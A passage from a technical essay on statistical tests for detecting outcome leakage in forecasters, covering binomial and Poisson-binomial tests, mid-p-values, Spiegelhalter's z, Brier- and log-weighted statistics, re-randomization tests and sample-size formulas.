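The required hit rate approaches 50% slowly as the number of flips grows, because chance variation in the hit rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips. A hundred times as many flips reduces the required margin above 50% to about a tenth.

In the fourth column, the true false-alarm rate is always below the intended 5%. With 200 flips, an honest guesser gets at least 113 right with probability 3.8% and at least 112 right with probability 5.2%. No threshold gives a rate between these two, because the number of correct guesses is always a whole number. Statisticians call this *discreteness*, and they call a test *conservative* if its false-alarm rate is lower than its stated rate. A conservative test also misses some leaks that a test at the full 5% would catch.

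Discreteness is worst in very small samples. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (Habiger and Rudra, 2026) illustrates this with five coin flips and an intended false-alarm rate of 10%. A fair coin gives five heads with probability 3.1% and four or more with probability 18.75%, so a tester who must stay under 10% can report a finding only after five heads, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. One remedy is to always report a finding after five heads and to use a separate random draw to report one after four heads with probability 0.44. The false-alarm rate is then exactly 10%, but two testers with identical data may reach opposite conclusions.

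Habiger and Rudra rely less on this extra draw by using the order of the flips. They rank the five sequences with four heads so that some always count as a finding, others never do, and only one needs the random draw. The test has the same false-alarm rate and power as before. But the tester has to choose the ranking before seeing the data, or they could pick one that gives the result they want.

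A more common compromise is the *mid-p-value*, which Lancaster introduced in 1961. It counts only half the probability of the observed score, plus the full probability of every higher score. Others use the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, as an approximation. The result then depends on whether they apply the *continuity correction*, which subtracts half a hit from the score to allow for the gaps between whole numbers. For 200 flips, the methods give these p-values:

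| Method | 112 hits | 113 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.052 | 0.038 |
| Mid-p | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Normal, no correction | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Normal, with correction | 0.052 | 0.039 |

The normal approximation nearly reproduces the mid-p-value without a continuity correction, and the exact test with one. A tester who uses mid-p with a 5% limit would report leakage at 112 or more hits, which gives a false alarm rate of 5.2%. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) notes that a mid-p-value from discrete data is not strictly a valid p-value. The overshoot is small here, and mid-p is useful for combining many small tests, where the conservatism of exact p-values accumulates. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson, 2015) derives limits that allow such combinations without too many false alarms.

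For a single leak test, the exact version is the better choice because computers calculate it instantly and an accusation of leakage should not rest on a test with a higher false-alarm rate than stated. The tester can recover some of the lost power by adding one flip. With 201 flips, the threshold is still 113, and the false-alarm rate rises from 3.8% to 4.5%.

The normal approximation can be much worse if the tester also estimates the spread from the data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small evaluations of language models and found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% error bars contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model got every question right, the error bar had zero width.

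On ordinary benchmarks, researchers have to estimate the spread of the scores, but for a fair coin the spread follows from the null hypothesis. If a forecaster gets 15 of 20 flips right, the p-value is 0.005 with the estimated spread, 0.013 with the known spread, and 0.021 with the exact binomial test.

### Classifiers that find patterns in noise

Neuroscientists meet the same problem when they train a program, called a classifier, to tell from brain recordings what a person saw or did. With two options, chance is 50%, but a classifier can score 65% by luck when there are few samples. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) generated 100 sets of random numbers, split each at random into two or four classes, and trained three standard kinds of classifier to tell the classes apart. Although there was no real difference to learn, classifiers given fewer than 100 samples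 sometimes scored 70% with two classes and 50% with four. Changing the classifier or repeating the procedure up to twenty times made almost no difference.

They repeated the exercise with real brain recordings from eight people, taken just before a stimulus. For four people the labels were arbitrary, and for the other four they were the real events that followed, which the brain signals could not yet reflect. As with random numbers, accuracy strayed far from chance in small samples.

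Combrisson and Jerbi recommend thresholds that depend on the sample size and supply a table of them. For two classes at the 5% significance level, the thresholds are 62.5% for 40 samples, 58% for 100 and 56% for 200. Accuracy has to exceed these figures to be significant. Exactly 62.5% of 40 is 25 hits, which has a p-value of 0.077, and exactly 56% of 200 is 112 hits, the case above that just missed significance.

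The offset comes from the software function they used, which returns the smallest count at which the cumulative probability reaches 95%. The first significant count is one higher. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* applies the table correctly, requiring an accuracy *above* 56% for 200 trials. *From pronounced to imagined* uses the same function to obtain a threshold of 58.75% for 80 trials, or 47 hits. Treating 47 hits as significant would give a false-alarm rate of 7.3%.

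It is fair to object that this only restates the need for a significance test. Nobody trained in statistics thinks that 60% is significant merely because it is higher than 50%, and the binomial distribution already predicts that random data will scatter widely in small samples. Combrisson and Jerbi's claim that the 50% level holds only for infinite samples is also misleading. The *expected* hit rate is 50% for any number of flips, but a lucky score can stray further from it when there are fewer flips. Still, they list 15 published studies that, by their account, did not allow for sample size when assessing accuracy, so some researchers apparently needed the reminder. Müller-Putz, Scherer and colleagues had given the same warning seven years earlier in *Better than random?* (2008).

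A more technical objection is that the binomial test can give p-values that are too small under *cross-validation*, the procedure in these studies. The researcher trains the classifier on most of the samples, tests it on the rest, and rotates until every sample has been tested. Each sample therefore helps to train the classifier that guesses the others, so the hits are not independent. Slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health recommend a permutation test when cross-validation is used and the binomial test when it is not. A permutation test shuffles the labels many times and repeats the whole analysis each time to show which accuracies arise by chance. A forecaster guessing fresh coin flips has not been trained on any of them, so the binomial test applies without this complication.

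### Events with different chances

Suppose a test consists of 200 events that each happen with probability 0.1. A forecaster who answers "no" every time will be right about 180 times, a hit rate of 90%. A binomial test against coin flipping would give a p-value of about 10⁻³³, even though the forecaster knows only the odds.

The remedy is to compare each guess with its own probability of being right, written πᵢ for event i. Here a guess of "no" has πᵢ = 0.9 and a guess of "yes" has πᵢ = 0.1. On the Beacon question, naming the largest group of pairs has πᵢ = 144/256 and naming "00" has πᵢ = 1/256. If hitᵢ is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, the test statistic is

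z = Σ(hitᵢ − πᵢ) / √Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ).

The numerator is the number of hits minus the number expected. The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of hits under the null hypothesis, if the draws are independent. For a large test, a z above 1.645 is significant at 5%. With fair coins, all the πᵢ are 1/2 and z is the statistic for the normal approximation to the binomial test, without a continuity correction.

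Suppose a second forecaster says "yes" to 20 of the 200 events and "no" to the others. Twenty events happen, including eight of the 20 she picked, where chance would predict two. She is right 8 times with "yes" and 168 times with "no", which makes 176 hits, or 88%. That is less than the 90% an uninformed forecaster can expect from always saying "no". But by chance, her guesses would have an expected total of 20 × 0.1 + 180 × 0.9 = 164 hits, with a standard deviation of 4.24, so z is 2.83.

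The exact version uses the *Poisson-binomial distribution*, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with unequal chances. A computer can build it up one event at a time. It starts with a probability of 1 for zero hits, and for each new event it updates the probability of every possible count k:

new P(k) = (1 − πᵢ) × old P(k) + πᵢ × old P(k − 1).

The first term covers a wrong guess, which leaves the count at k, and the second covers a right guess, which raises the count from k − 1 to k. After the last event, the tester sums the upper tail as before. For the forecaster with 176 hits, the exact p-value is 0.0018, compared with 0.0023 from z.

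The approximation did well here, but its general guarantee is weak. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, cite a proof that its error in any cumulative probability is at most 0.79 divided by the standard deviation. In this example the limit is 0.19, which is far too loose for a test at the 5% level. The real error is usually much smaller, but a tester with few events or very unequal chances has good reason to use the exact distribution.

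A simpler method is to average the πᵢ and use the ordinary binomial test. Tang and Tang also describe Hoeffding's proof that, among all such distributions with the same mean, the ordinary binomial is the most spread out. For scores at least one hit above the mean, the simpler method therefore never gives too small a p-value, but it can miss a leak. The average πᵢ in the example is 0.82, which gives a p-value of about 0.014, nearly eight times the exact one.

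Counting correct guesses is an insensitive test for events like these. If a tip raises the probability of an event from 0.1 to 0.3, a forecaster who wants to be right as often as possible will still say "no", so the count won't reflect her leaked information. Even when she does say "yes", most of the random variation in the total comes from her 180 "no" guesses. A tester who had planned to look only at the 20 "yes" guesses would have found eight correct where two were expected by chance, with a p-value of 0.0004.

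### Worse than chance

So far the test has counted only unusually high scores, but a score can also be too low to be explained by luck. Someone has to know the answers to get them wrong reliably. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect in Japan who replied "I do not know" even to single-digit sums. Tsuji, who was examining him for the court, laid out two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect picked the wrong set more than ten times in a row. The probability of guessing wrong ten times in a row is 1/1,024, so the suspect could evidently add up the coins. Another suspect got only 5 out of 22 right, and the probability of scoring that low by guessing is 0.8%.

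A low score on control events can likewise come from a forecaster who knows the outcomes and avoids giving them, but it can also have more ordinary causes. The tester may have coded heads as 1 in one file and as 0 in another, so that leaked outcomes produce a low score instead of a high one. The forecaster may have misunderstood which answer to give. Steffens and colleagues add equipment faults and fatigue, and describe an exhausted child whose score on the last hearing test fell well below the range expected from guessing.

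A balanced list of ten heads and ten tails can produce low scores too. Suppose a tester hides one flip, shows a forecaster the other nineteen, and asks for the hidden result. If the hidden flip is heads, the forecaster sees nine heads and ten tails. A forecaster who always guesses the more common side will say "tails" and be wrong. If the tester repeats this with each flip hidden in turn, that forecaster scores 0 out of 20.

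A forecaster who wants to hide a leak can do better by aiming for a score near chance. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report from earlier laboratory studies that about 40% of people who fake a memory loss or disability choose wrong answers, while 45–50% mix right and wrong answers to score near chance. They asked volunteers to feign red-green colour blindness and analysed 73 who used the mixing strategy over 100 trials. In the standard version of the test, the number of right answers did not distinguish these people from simulated guessers.

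The pattern of right and wrong answers distinguished fakers from guessers to some extent. People who try to look random switch too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. In the standard version, a faker switched more often than a simulated guesser in roughly 69% of comparisons. When the volunteers saw squares of varying transparency, the difference was not statistically significant. A tester can check for excess switching on coin flips without a simulation, because under the null hypothesis the hits and misses are also a sequence of fair flips, and the number of switches in n flips has a binomial distribution with n − 1 trials.

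### One side or two

A *one-sided* test counts only scores on one side of chance as evidence, and a *two-sided* test counts scores on both sides. The two-sided test splits its allowed false alarms between high and low scores, so it needs a more extreme result. With 200 flips and a 5% limit on false alarms, the one-sided test indicates leakage at 113 or more hits, and the usual two-sided test does so at 115 or more, or at 85 or fewer.

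Whether the test is one-sided or two-sided can change the conclusion. Müller-Putz and colleagues conclude that a classifier with 59 hits in 100 trials does not differ significantly from a random one, because 59 lies inside their two-sided 95% range of 40.39 to 59.61. The one-sided exact test is also valid, and it gives a significant p-value of 0.044. Users can miss this choice because the binomtest function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, is two-sided by default.

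When the chance of a correct guess is not 1/2, different methods can give different two-sided p-values. Someone who guesses "six" on each of 235 rolls of a fair die should be right about 39 times. If she is right 51 times, the one-sided p-value is 0.027. Doubling it gives 0.053, but adding up the probabilities of all scores no more likely than 51 gives 0.044, because the distribution is asymmetric.

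A one-sided test fits the question of whether a forecaster's accuracy is above chance, and it has more power than a two-sided test to detect an ordinary leak. The tester has to choose it before seeing the score. With 200 flips, choosing the test's direction to match the score raises the false-alarm rate from 3.8% to 7.7%.

Because scores are whole numbers, the one-sided test with 200 flips leaves 1.2 percentage points of its 5% false-alarm allowance unused. A tester can use most of this remainder by also deciding in advance to investigate a score of 83 or lower, which an honest guesser gets with probability 1.0%. The total false-alarm rate is then 4.8%, and the test can also detect a reversed file or a forecaster who avoids the right answers. It loses no power against an ordinary leak because the upper threshold stays at 113.

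## Testing with Brier and log scores

The hit count gives a guess made with 51% confidence the same weight as one made with 99%. A forecaster that has seen a few of the outcomes and guesses the rest may be confident only about the ones it has seen, and a test that uses the stated probabilities can then detect the leak with far fewer events. The obvious test, whether the average Brier score on coin flips is below 0.25, would have missed the forecaster with the weak but real tip, whose expected score was 0.33. To design a better test, the tester has to decide which hypothesis to test.

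### Two hypotheses about the same forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.9 on each of 200 coins. About 180 will land heads if the forecaster's probabilities are right, and about 100 if each coin has a 0.5 chance of heads regardless of the forecast. These are separate null hypotheses, called *calibration* and *no leakage*. A tester can check both on control events, but only calibration on ordinary questions, because nobody knows the true chances there.

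Calibration is a poor measure of what a forecaster knows. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter published a test of calibration in 1986, which he applied to medical forecasts. Let y be the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and q the forecast. Because y² = y, the Brier score splits into two parts:

(y − q)² = (y − q)(1 − 2q) + q(1 − q).

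The last term is the score the forecaster should expect if q is right. The other term is the surprise, which averages zero if q is right and has a variance of (1 − 2q)²q(1 − q). Adding up the surprises over all events and dividing by their standard deviation gives *Spiegelhalter's z*:

z = Σ(y − q)(1 − 2q) / √Σ(1 − 2q)²q(1 − q).

If the forecasts are right and the events independent, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution. A high value means the Brier score is worse than the forecaster's own probabilities imply, usually because of overconfidence.

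*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives this formula correctly, but some web pages leave out the square root, including *Spiegelhalter's Z-test* in the documentation for the Python package calzone. If a forecaster gives 200 events a probability of 0.9 and only 170 happen, z is 8/√11.52 = 2.36, which is significant at the 5% level. Without the root, z would be 0.69, which is not. The package itself evidently takes the root, because its p-value fell below 0.05 in 4.9% of 10,000 simulated datasets with calibrated forecasts.

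The factor 1 − 2q also prevents the test from detecting errors in forecasts of 0.5, where the factor is zero. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) notes that the factor makes the test more sensitive to errors in forecasts near 0 or 1. If a forecaster always answers 0.5, every event scores exactly 0.25, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and z is undefined. Suppose 140 of 200 flips land heads. This is 5.7 standard deviations above the mean for a fair coin, so the answer of 0.5 is clearly wrong, but the Brier score is still 0.25. A tester who wants to check that the coin is fair should therefore count heads.

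The log score has the same limitation, because an answer of 0.5 scores ln 0.5 whether or not the event happens. Lane lists a log-score counterpart of Spiegelhalter's numerator, the *entropic calibration difference*, which averages (q − y) × ln(q/(1 − q)). It is positive for overconfident forecasters, and its terms are also always zero at q = 0.5.

Lane also cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately worsened a classifier's calibration. Spiegelhalter's z gave weaker evidence of the miscalibration than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older method that sorts forecasts into groups.

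The larger problem with using Spiegelhalter's z as a leak test is that it tests calibration, not leakage. The table shows approximate expected results on 200 fair coins for three forecasters from the earlier comparison. The last column uses the test of no leakage derived below.

| Forecaster | Spiegelhalter's z | z for leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a side at random and gives it 0.8 | 10.6 | 0 |
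| Gets a tip that is right 90% of the time and gives it 0.9 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Gets a tip that is right 60% of the time and gives it 0.9 | 14.1 | 2.8 |

A tester who used Spiegelhalter's z to look for leaks would wrongly flag the forecaster who knows nothing and miss the one who has an excellent tip.

### The gain over chance

A test of no leakage compares the forecaster with someone who always gives the chance probability p₀. Let d = q − p₀ be the distance by which a forecast strays from chance. The forecaster's gain on one event is the Brier score for answering p₀ minus the Brier score for answering q:

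(y − p₀)² − (y − q)² = 2d(y − p₀) − d².

The term 2d(y − p₀) is positive when the forecast differs from p₀ in the direction of the actual outcome. Without leakage, it averages zero whatever the forecaster does. The term −d² is a penalty for departing from p₀, and it is the same for heads and tails.

Because of this penalty, a forecaster with a leak can score worse than chance. Let e be the *edge*, the event's true probability given everything the forecaster knows, minus p₀. The expected gain is then 2de − d², which is negative whenever d is more than twice e. A tip that is right 60% of the time gives an edge of 0.1, so a forecaster who gives the tipped outcome a probability above 0.7 can expect to do worse than someone who knows nothing. At 0.9, the expected gain is 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.08 per flip. Over 200 flips, this forecaster needs more than 140 hits for an average score below 0.25,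 which happens less than 0.3% of the time. But the forecaster has about an 86% chance of getting at least 113 hits, enough for the binomial test to detect the leak.

The remedy is to remove the penalty and test what remains. Economists use the same correction when they compare a simple forecasting model with a larger one that contains it. If the extra variables are useless, estimating their effects adds noise to the larger model's forecasts, so its squared error should be larger. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, split the difference in squared errors as above and add the penalty back. They ran 48 sets of simulations with useless extra variables and an intended false-alarm rate of 10%. The median false-alarm rate was below 1% without the correction, which made the test far too cautious, and about 8% with it.

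Clark and West have to estimate both models and the spread of the errors, so their test is only approximately valid. With control events, p₀ and the variance of each draw, p₀(1 − p₀), are known. The statistic for leakage is

T = Σw(y − p₀) / √Σw²p₀(1 − p₀),

where w is the weight given to each event. For the Brier score, w = d. (The factor of 2 cancels.) If the draws are independent and the forecasts carry no information about them, T has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In a large test with no dominant event, a value above 1.645 is significant at 5%, one-sided.

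*Predicating Predictivity* (2019), a blog post on chess cheating, generalizes Spiegelhalter's z to compare the Brier score with its expected value under any probabilities the tester chooses. Using the forecasts as those probabilities tests calibration, and using the events' actual chances tests for leakage. For fair coins, the leakage statistic is T with its sign reversed.

For other events, however, testing the raw Brier score is valid but inefficient, because it uses the weight 1 − 2q instead of d. Suppose that every event has a chance of 0.1 and the forecaster answers 0.05 or 0.15 equally often. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.7, which are so similar that the statistic mostly reflects how many events occurred, regardless of how good the forecasts were. Such a test needs about 65 times as many events as one with w = d. Using the gain over chance instead of the raw Brier score avoids this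 inefficiency.

### Hits, Brier and log scores as weights

The log score leads to the same kind of sum. The *logit* of a probability q is ln(q/(1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds. The gain in log score over someone who answers p₀ is

(y − p₀)(logit q − logit p₀) − D(p₀‖q),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier. It is again a fixed penalty, because it does not depend on the outcome. Removing it leaves the statistic T with w = logit q − logit p₀.

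The hit count fits the pattern too. If the forecaster guesses whichever side of a coin it thinks more likely, a hit minus the 1/2 expected by chance equals y − 1/2 when d is positive and −(y − 1/2) when d is negative. The weight is therefore the sign of d, +1 or −1. For a coin, the three weights are:

| Stated probability of heads | Hit count | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
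| 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 4.60 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 0.4999 | 9.21 |

Multiplying every weight in a column by the same number leaves T unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter. A forecast of 0.99 counts about five times as much as a forecast of 0.6 under the Brier score and about eleven times as much under the log score. Between 0.99 and 0.9999, the Brier weight hardly changes, while the log weight doubles. The log weight is infinite at a forecast of 1, so a tester who uses log weights should first limit the forecasts to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

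For events with unequal chances, the hit count can even give a weight the wrong sign. In the earlier example, a tip raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.3, so d is +0.2, but the guess is still "no", which has a weight of −1.

Any weights give a valid test if they depend only on the forecasts and the chances, because under the null hypothesis the forecasts add no information about the draws beyond the chances. The tester may therefore cap extreme forecasts or ignore those close to chance, provided the rule is settled before any results are seen, but may not choose events by their outcomes. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" whose forecasts were always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the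 extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist appeared to be better. Similarly, a forecaster who always says "heads" is right every time if only the coins that landed heads are counted.

### Which weights find a leak most easily

The best weights depend on where the forecaster's information is. If it has an edge e on each event (zero for coins it knows nothing about), the expected value of T is approximately

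Σwe / √Σw²v, where v = p₀(1 − p₀).

The larger this value, the greater the power, at least for modest leaks, which barely change the spread of T. The *Cauchy–Schwarz inequality* shows how large it can get. For any two lists of numbers a and b, (Σab)² is at most Σa² × Σb², and the two sides are equal only if one list is a multiple of the other. Setting a = w√v and b = e/√v gives

Σwe ≤ √Σw²v × √Σ(e²/v).

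Dividing by √Σw²v shows that the expected T can't exceed √Σ(e²/v), which it reaches when w is proportional to e/v. All fair coins have the same v, so the best weights for them are proportional to the edge, the true information on each coin.

The tester doesn't know the forecaster's edge, and the three tests correspond to different assumptions about it. Brier weights are best for coins if the forecaster's stated confidence is proportional to its edge on each coin. Overconfidence by a constant factor does no harm, because the factor cancels. The hit count is best if the forecaster has the same edge on every coin, whatever confidence it states.

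The division by v matters when events have different chances. Suppose one tip raises the probability of a coin landing heads from 0.50 to 0.51, and another raises the probability of a rare event from 0.01 to 0.02. The edge is 0.01 in both cases, but the rare event has far less random variation, so its best weight is 25 times the coin's. The Brier weights are the same for both. The log weight is about 18 times larger for the rare event, because for small d the difference in logits is close to d/v. A test that mixes coins with lotteries should therefore use log weights or divide the Brier weights by v.

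The Neyman–Pearson lemma also provides a more exact argument for the log score. It states that the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses, at a given false-alarm rate, uses the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Lerch and colleagues explain that the logarithm of this ratio is the difference between two log scores. If a forecaster's stated probabilities are exactly right, no test for leakage has more power than one based on the forecaster's log-score gain. Lerch and colleagues add that on ordinary forecasts, the tester has to estimate the threshold for significance, which can push the false-alarm rate above or below its intended level. With control events, the tester can calculate the threshold from the known chances.

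The choice of score matters only if the forecaster's confidence varies. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) shows that when two forecasters each give the same answer every time, the likelihood ratio and the difference in scores lead to the same decision. Similarly, if a forecaster always assigns a probability of 0.8 to the side of the coin it favours, every weight has the same size, so the hit count, Brier weights and log weights all give the same test.

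### Two leaks with the same hit rate

An example shows how much the weights matter. A model has information about 5% of the coins. On these, it gives one side a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. On the other 95%, it gives a probability of 0.49 or 0.51 at random. Its overall hit rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52%.

A one-sided test at 5% with 80% power needs approximately (1.645 + 0.842)²/g² = 6.18/g² events, where g is the average contribution of one event to Σw(y − p₀), divided by the standard deviation of that contribution under the null hypothesis. For the hit count, g = 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, so the test needs about 3,900 coins. For Brier weights, the average contribution is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.008, because only the known coins contribute to it. The standard deviation is ½√(0.05 × 0.4² + 0.95 × 0.01²) = 0.045, so g is about 0.178 and the test needs about 200 coins.

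The reduction is large because the hit count includes the random variation from 95 uninformed guesses for every five informed ones, while Brier weights are close to zero for the uninformed guesses.

Suppose a different model also has a hit rate of 52%, but its hit rate is the same at every level of confidence, and |d|, the distance of its forecast from 1/2, is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Weighting by confidence then only adds noise. It multiplies the number of events needed by the average of d² divided by the square of the average of |d|, which is (1/12)/(1/16) = 4/3. Log weights vary more, so they require even more events.

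| Leak | Hit count | Brier weights | Log weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows something about 5% of coins and is confident only there | 3,900 | 200 | 200 |
| Confidence is unrelated to the leak | 3,900 | 5,200 | 6,600 |

These two cases suggest Brier weights as the default for coins, since they need a third more events in one case but only a twentieth as many in the other. The increase can be larger than a third, however. Suppose a model makes the same forecasts as the one in the first row, 0.9 on 5% of coins and 0.49 or 0.51 on the rest, but is right 52% of the time in both groups. Its confident answers carry no more information than the others but dominate the sum, so the Brier test would need about 36,000 coins.

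A tester who doesn't know which kind of leak to expect can run both the hit count and the Brier test, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The overall false-alarm rate is then at most 5%, and the tester needs at most about 27% more events than for the better test alone. The extra events seem worthwhile as protection against a wrong guess about how the model uses its confidence. Running both tests at 5% and reporting the better result would raise the overall rate above 5%.

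### Accuracy as a test statistic

Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, argue more broadly against testing with accuracy. When a classifier trained on brain recordings beats chance, neuroscientists often conclude that the brain region carries information, such as whether a sound was a voice. A *location test* uses no classifier and directly checks whether the average recordings differ between voices and other sounds.

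In simulations with 40 samples of 23 measurements each, the location tests generally had more power. The researchers deduce from earlier theoretical work that one standard classifier, trained on half of the data and tested on the other half, needs at least 2π (about 6.3) times as many samples as the matching location test. They also reanalysed brain scans from a study in which about 200 participants listened to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. The location test found 1,232 regions that distinguished the sounds. The accuracy test found 441, including 399 that the location test also found.

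Rosenblatt and colleagues give four reasons for the difference, two of which don't apply to a forecaster answering questions about coins. Nobody splits the flips into training and test sets, so the test loses no data to a split. The tester also has no classifier to *regularize* (restrain from fitting noise), so can't choose an amount of regularization that suits prediction better than testing.

A hit count can take only whole values, but this discreteness explains little of the gap in the examples above. In the researchers' simulations, breaking ties at random to use the full false-alarm rate helped only slightly.

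Their remaining reason is that they simulated a shift in averages, which location tests are designed to find. Similarly, Brier weights do best on control events when the forecaster's confidence tracks its knowledge. But the ratio of 6.3 doesn't apply to control events. If a forecaster's confidence matches its edge and is spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the hit count needs only a third more events than Brier weights. The ratio was about 20 in the example with the 5% leak because nearly all the information was in a few answers.

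They also claim that accuracy tests are never optimal. That may be right for brain recordings, but it is wrong for coin flips if the forecaster has the same edge at every level of confidence, because the hit count then weights the forecasts optimally. They accept accuracy tests for finding out whether a particular predictor can extract the information, as in a brain–computer interface. A leak test is for finding out whether the information is there at all, so their general advice to use more of the data than whether each forecast was right or wrong is sound when the stated probabilities are informative.

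### Redrawing the outcomes

With Brier or log weights, a few events can carry most of the weight, and the normal distribution can then be a poor approximation for T, even in a long test. Suppose a model answers 0.5 on 997 coins and 0.99 on the other three, and is right about all three. Only those three have any weight, and T is √3 = 1.73. The normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.042, so the tester would report leakage. But guessing gets all three right one time in eight, so the correct p-value is 0.125.

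A *re-randomization test* avoids the approximation by redrawing the outcomes:

1. The tester chooses the score and stores the forecasts before seeing any results.
2. The tester calculates the forecaster's total gain over chance on the real outcomes.
3. A computer redraws every outcome by the same procedure as the real draw and scores the same forecasts against the new outcomes.
4. It repeats this m times, for instance 9,999 times, and counts the number of redraws, b, in which the gain was at least as large as the real one.
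5. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

The tester can leave the penalty in the score. The forecasts stay fixed, so Σd² is the same in every redraw and can't affect the comparison. An overconfident forecaster with a leak may score very badly, but it will score even worse on most redraws.

Hemerik and Goeman (2019) prove in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* that this kind of test keeps its false-alarm rate whatever the guesser does. The title refers to an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A lady said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way, put all eight in random order, and asked her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 possible choices, so the probability of getting all four right by luck is 1/70 (1.4%), and of getting at least three right, 17/70 (24%).

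As with coin flips, a favourite pattern doesn't change these odds. If nobody tells the lady that there are four of each and she picks five, the test needs a new calculation but is still valid. Whatever she answers, if she can't tell the cups apart, the real order is equally likely to be any of the 70, and at most 5% of those orders can put her answers' score in the top 5%. The same argument works for any score and any method of forecasting.

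Exact enumeration also shows how the test behaves with the 5% leak. Suppose that ten of 200 coins have forecasts of 0.9 or 0.1, and the other 190 have forecasts of 0.49 or 0.51. The usual threshold of T > 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5.4%, because in practice T passes it when at least eight of the ten confident answers are right. The re-randomization test lowers the rate to 5% by using the forecasts near 0.5 to break ties among the cases with exactly eight right, much like the extra random draw that statisticians sometimes add to a binomial test. The re-randomization test has about 91% power if the model is right on each of the ten with probability 0.9, so the formula's figure of 200 coins for 80% power was somewhat pessimistic.

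The redraws have to copy the real procedure. The computer must shuffle ten heads and ten tails if the tester fixed the list at that split, or draw each outcome independently if the real outcomes were independent. Hemerik and Goeman point out that independent draws also allow smaller p-values. Eight flips have 256 possible lists, but only 70 if half must be heads, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/256 instead of 1/70.

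Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, consider "rerandomization test" a redundant name for a randomization test. They reserve "randomization test" for tests that rely on a physical act of randomization and call all others *quasi-randomization tests*, even if the calculation is the same. They illustrate the difference with a trial in which a Melbourne hospital withdrew some weekend services from six wards in random order. They compared average lengths of stay before and after the withdrawal. The p-value was 0.083 when they redrew the order of the wards, but zero to four decimal places when they shuffled the months of admission, which nobody had randomised. The smaller p-value relies on the assumption that patients admitted in different months are interchangeable, which seasonal illness could easily make false.

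Shuffling the real outcomes among the control events is a similar shortcut. It is harmless with fair coins, because every order of the same heads and tails is equally likely, but it can produce a false alarm when the events have different chances. Suppose that half the events have a chance of 0.1 and half a chance of 0.9, and an honest forecaster gives exactly these probabilities. Its expected Brier score is 0.09. After a shuffle, about half the events in each group will happen, and the score will be about 0.41. The forecaster would therefore score better on the real outcomes than on practically every shuffle, although it uses only the published odds. Redrawing each outcome with its own chance and comparing gains avoids this, because a forecaster who always answers p₀ has a gain of zero in every redraw and so a p-value of 1.

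Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that many published genetics programs left out the 1s added in the last step and used b/m, which can give a p-value of zero. Without leakage or ties, the real score is equally likely to take any place among the m + 1 scores, so the probability that at most b redraws score at least as well is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 20 redraws and a 5% limit, using b/m gives a false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 redraws the rate is 5.1%, and the excess hardly matters for one forecaster. But in a study of 30,000 genes with no real effects, about 30 would still get a p-value of exactly zero with 1,000 redraws, and no correction for the number of tests could remove them.

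## How many control events are needed

A test can keep its false-alarm rate and still have too few events to detect a leak. A tester who uses 20 coin flips and raises an alarm at 15 or more hits has less than a 6% chance of catching a guesser who sees one flip in ten. The number of flips needed depends on the probability p₀ of a hit by chance, the hit rate p₁ that the leak produces, and the risks of a false alarm and of a miss that the tester will accept. The difference p₁ − p₀ is the *excess hit rate*, δ.

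### The formula

Without a leak, the hits in n independent events average np₀, with a standard deviation of √(np₀(1 − p₀)). A tester who wants a false-alarm rate of α puts the threshold zα standard deviations above that average, where zα is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For 5%, zα is 1.645:

threshold = np₀ + zα√(np₀(1 − p₀)).

With a leak, the hits average np₁, with a standard deviation of √(np₁(1 − p₁)). Let β be the probability of missing the leak, so that the power is 1 − β. The threshold then has to lie zβ standard deviations below the new average. For 80% power, zβ is 0.842:

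threshold = np₁ − zβ√(np₁(1 − p₁)).

Both lines describe the same threshold. Setting them equal, dividing by √n and squaring gives

n ≈ [zα√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + zβ√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / δ².

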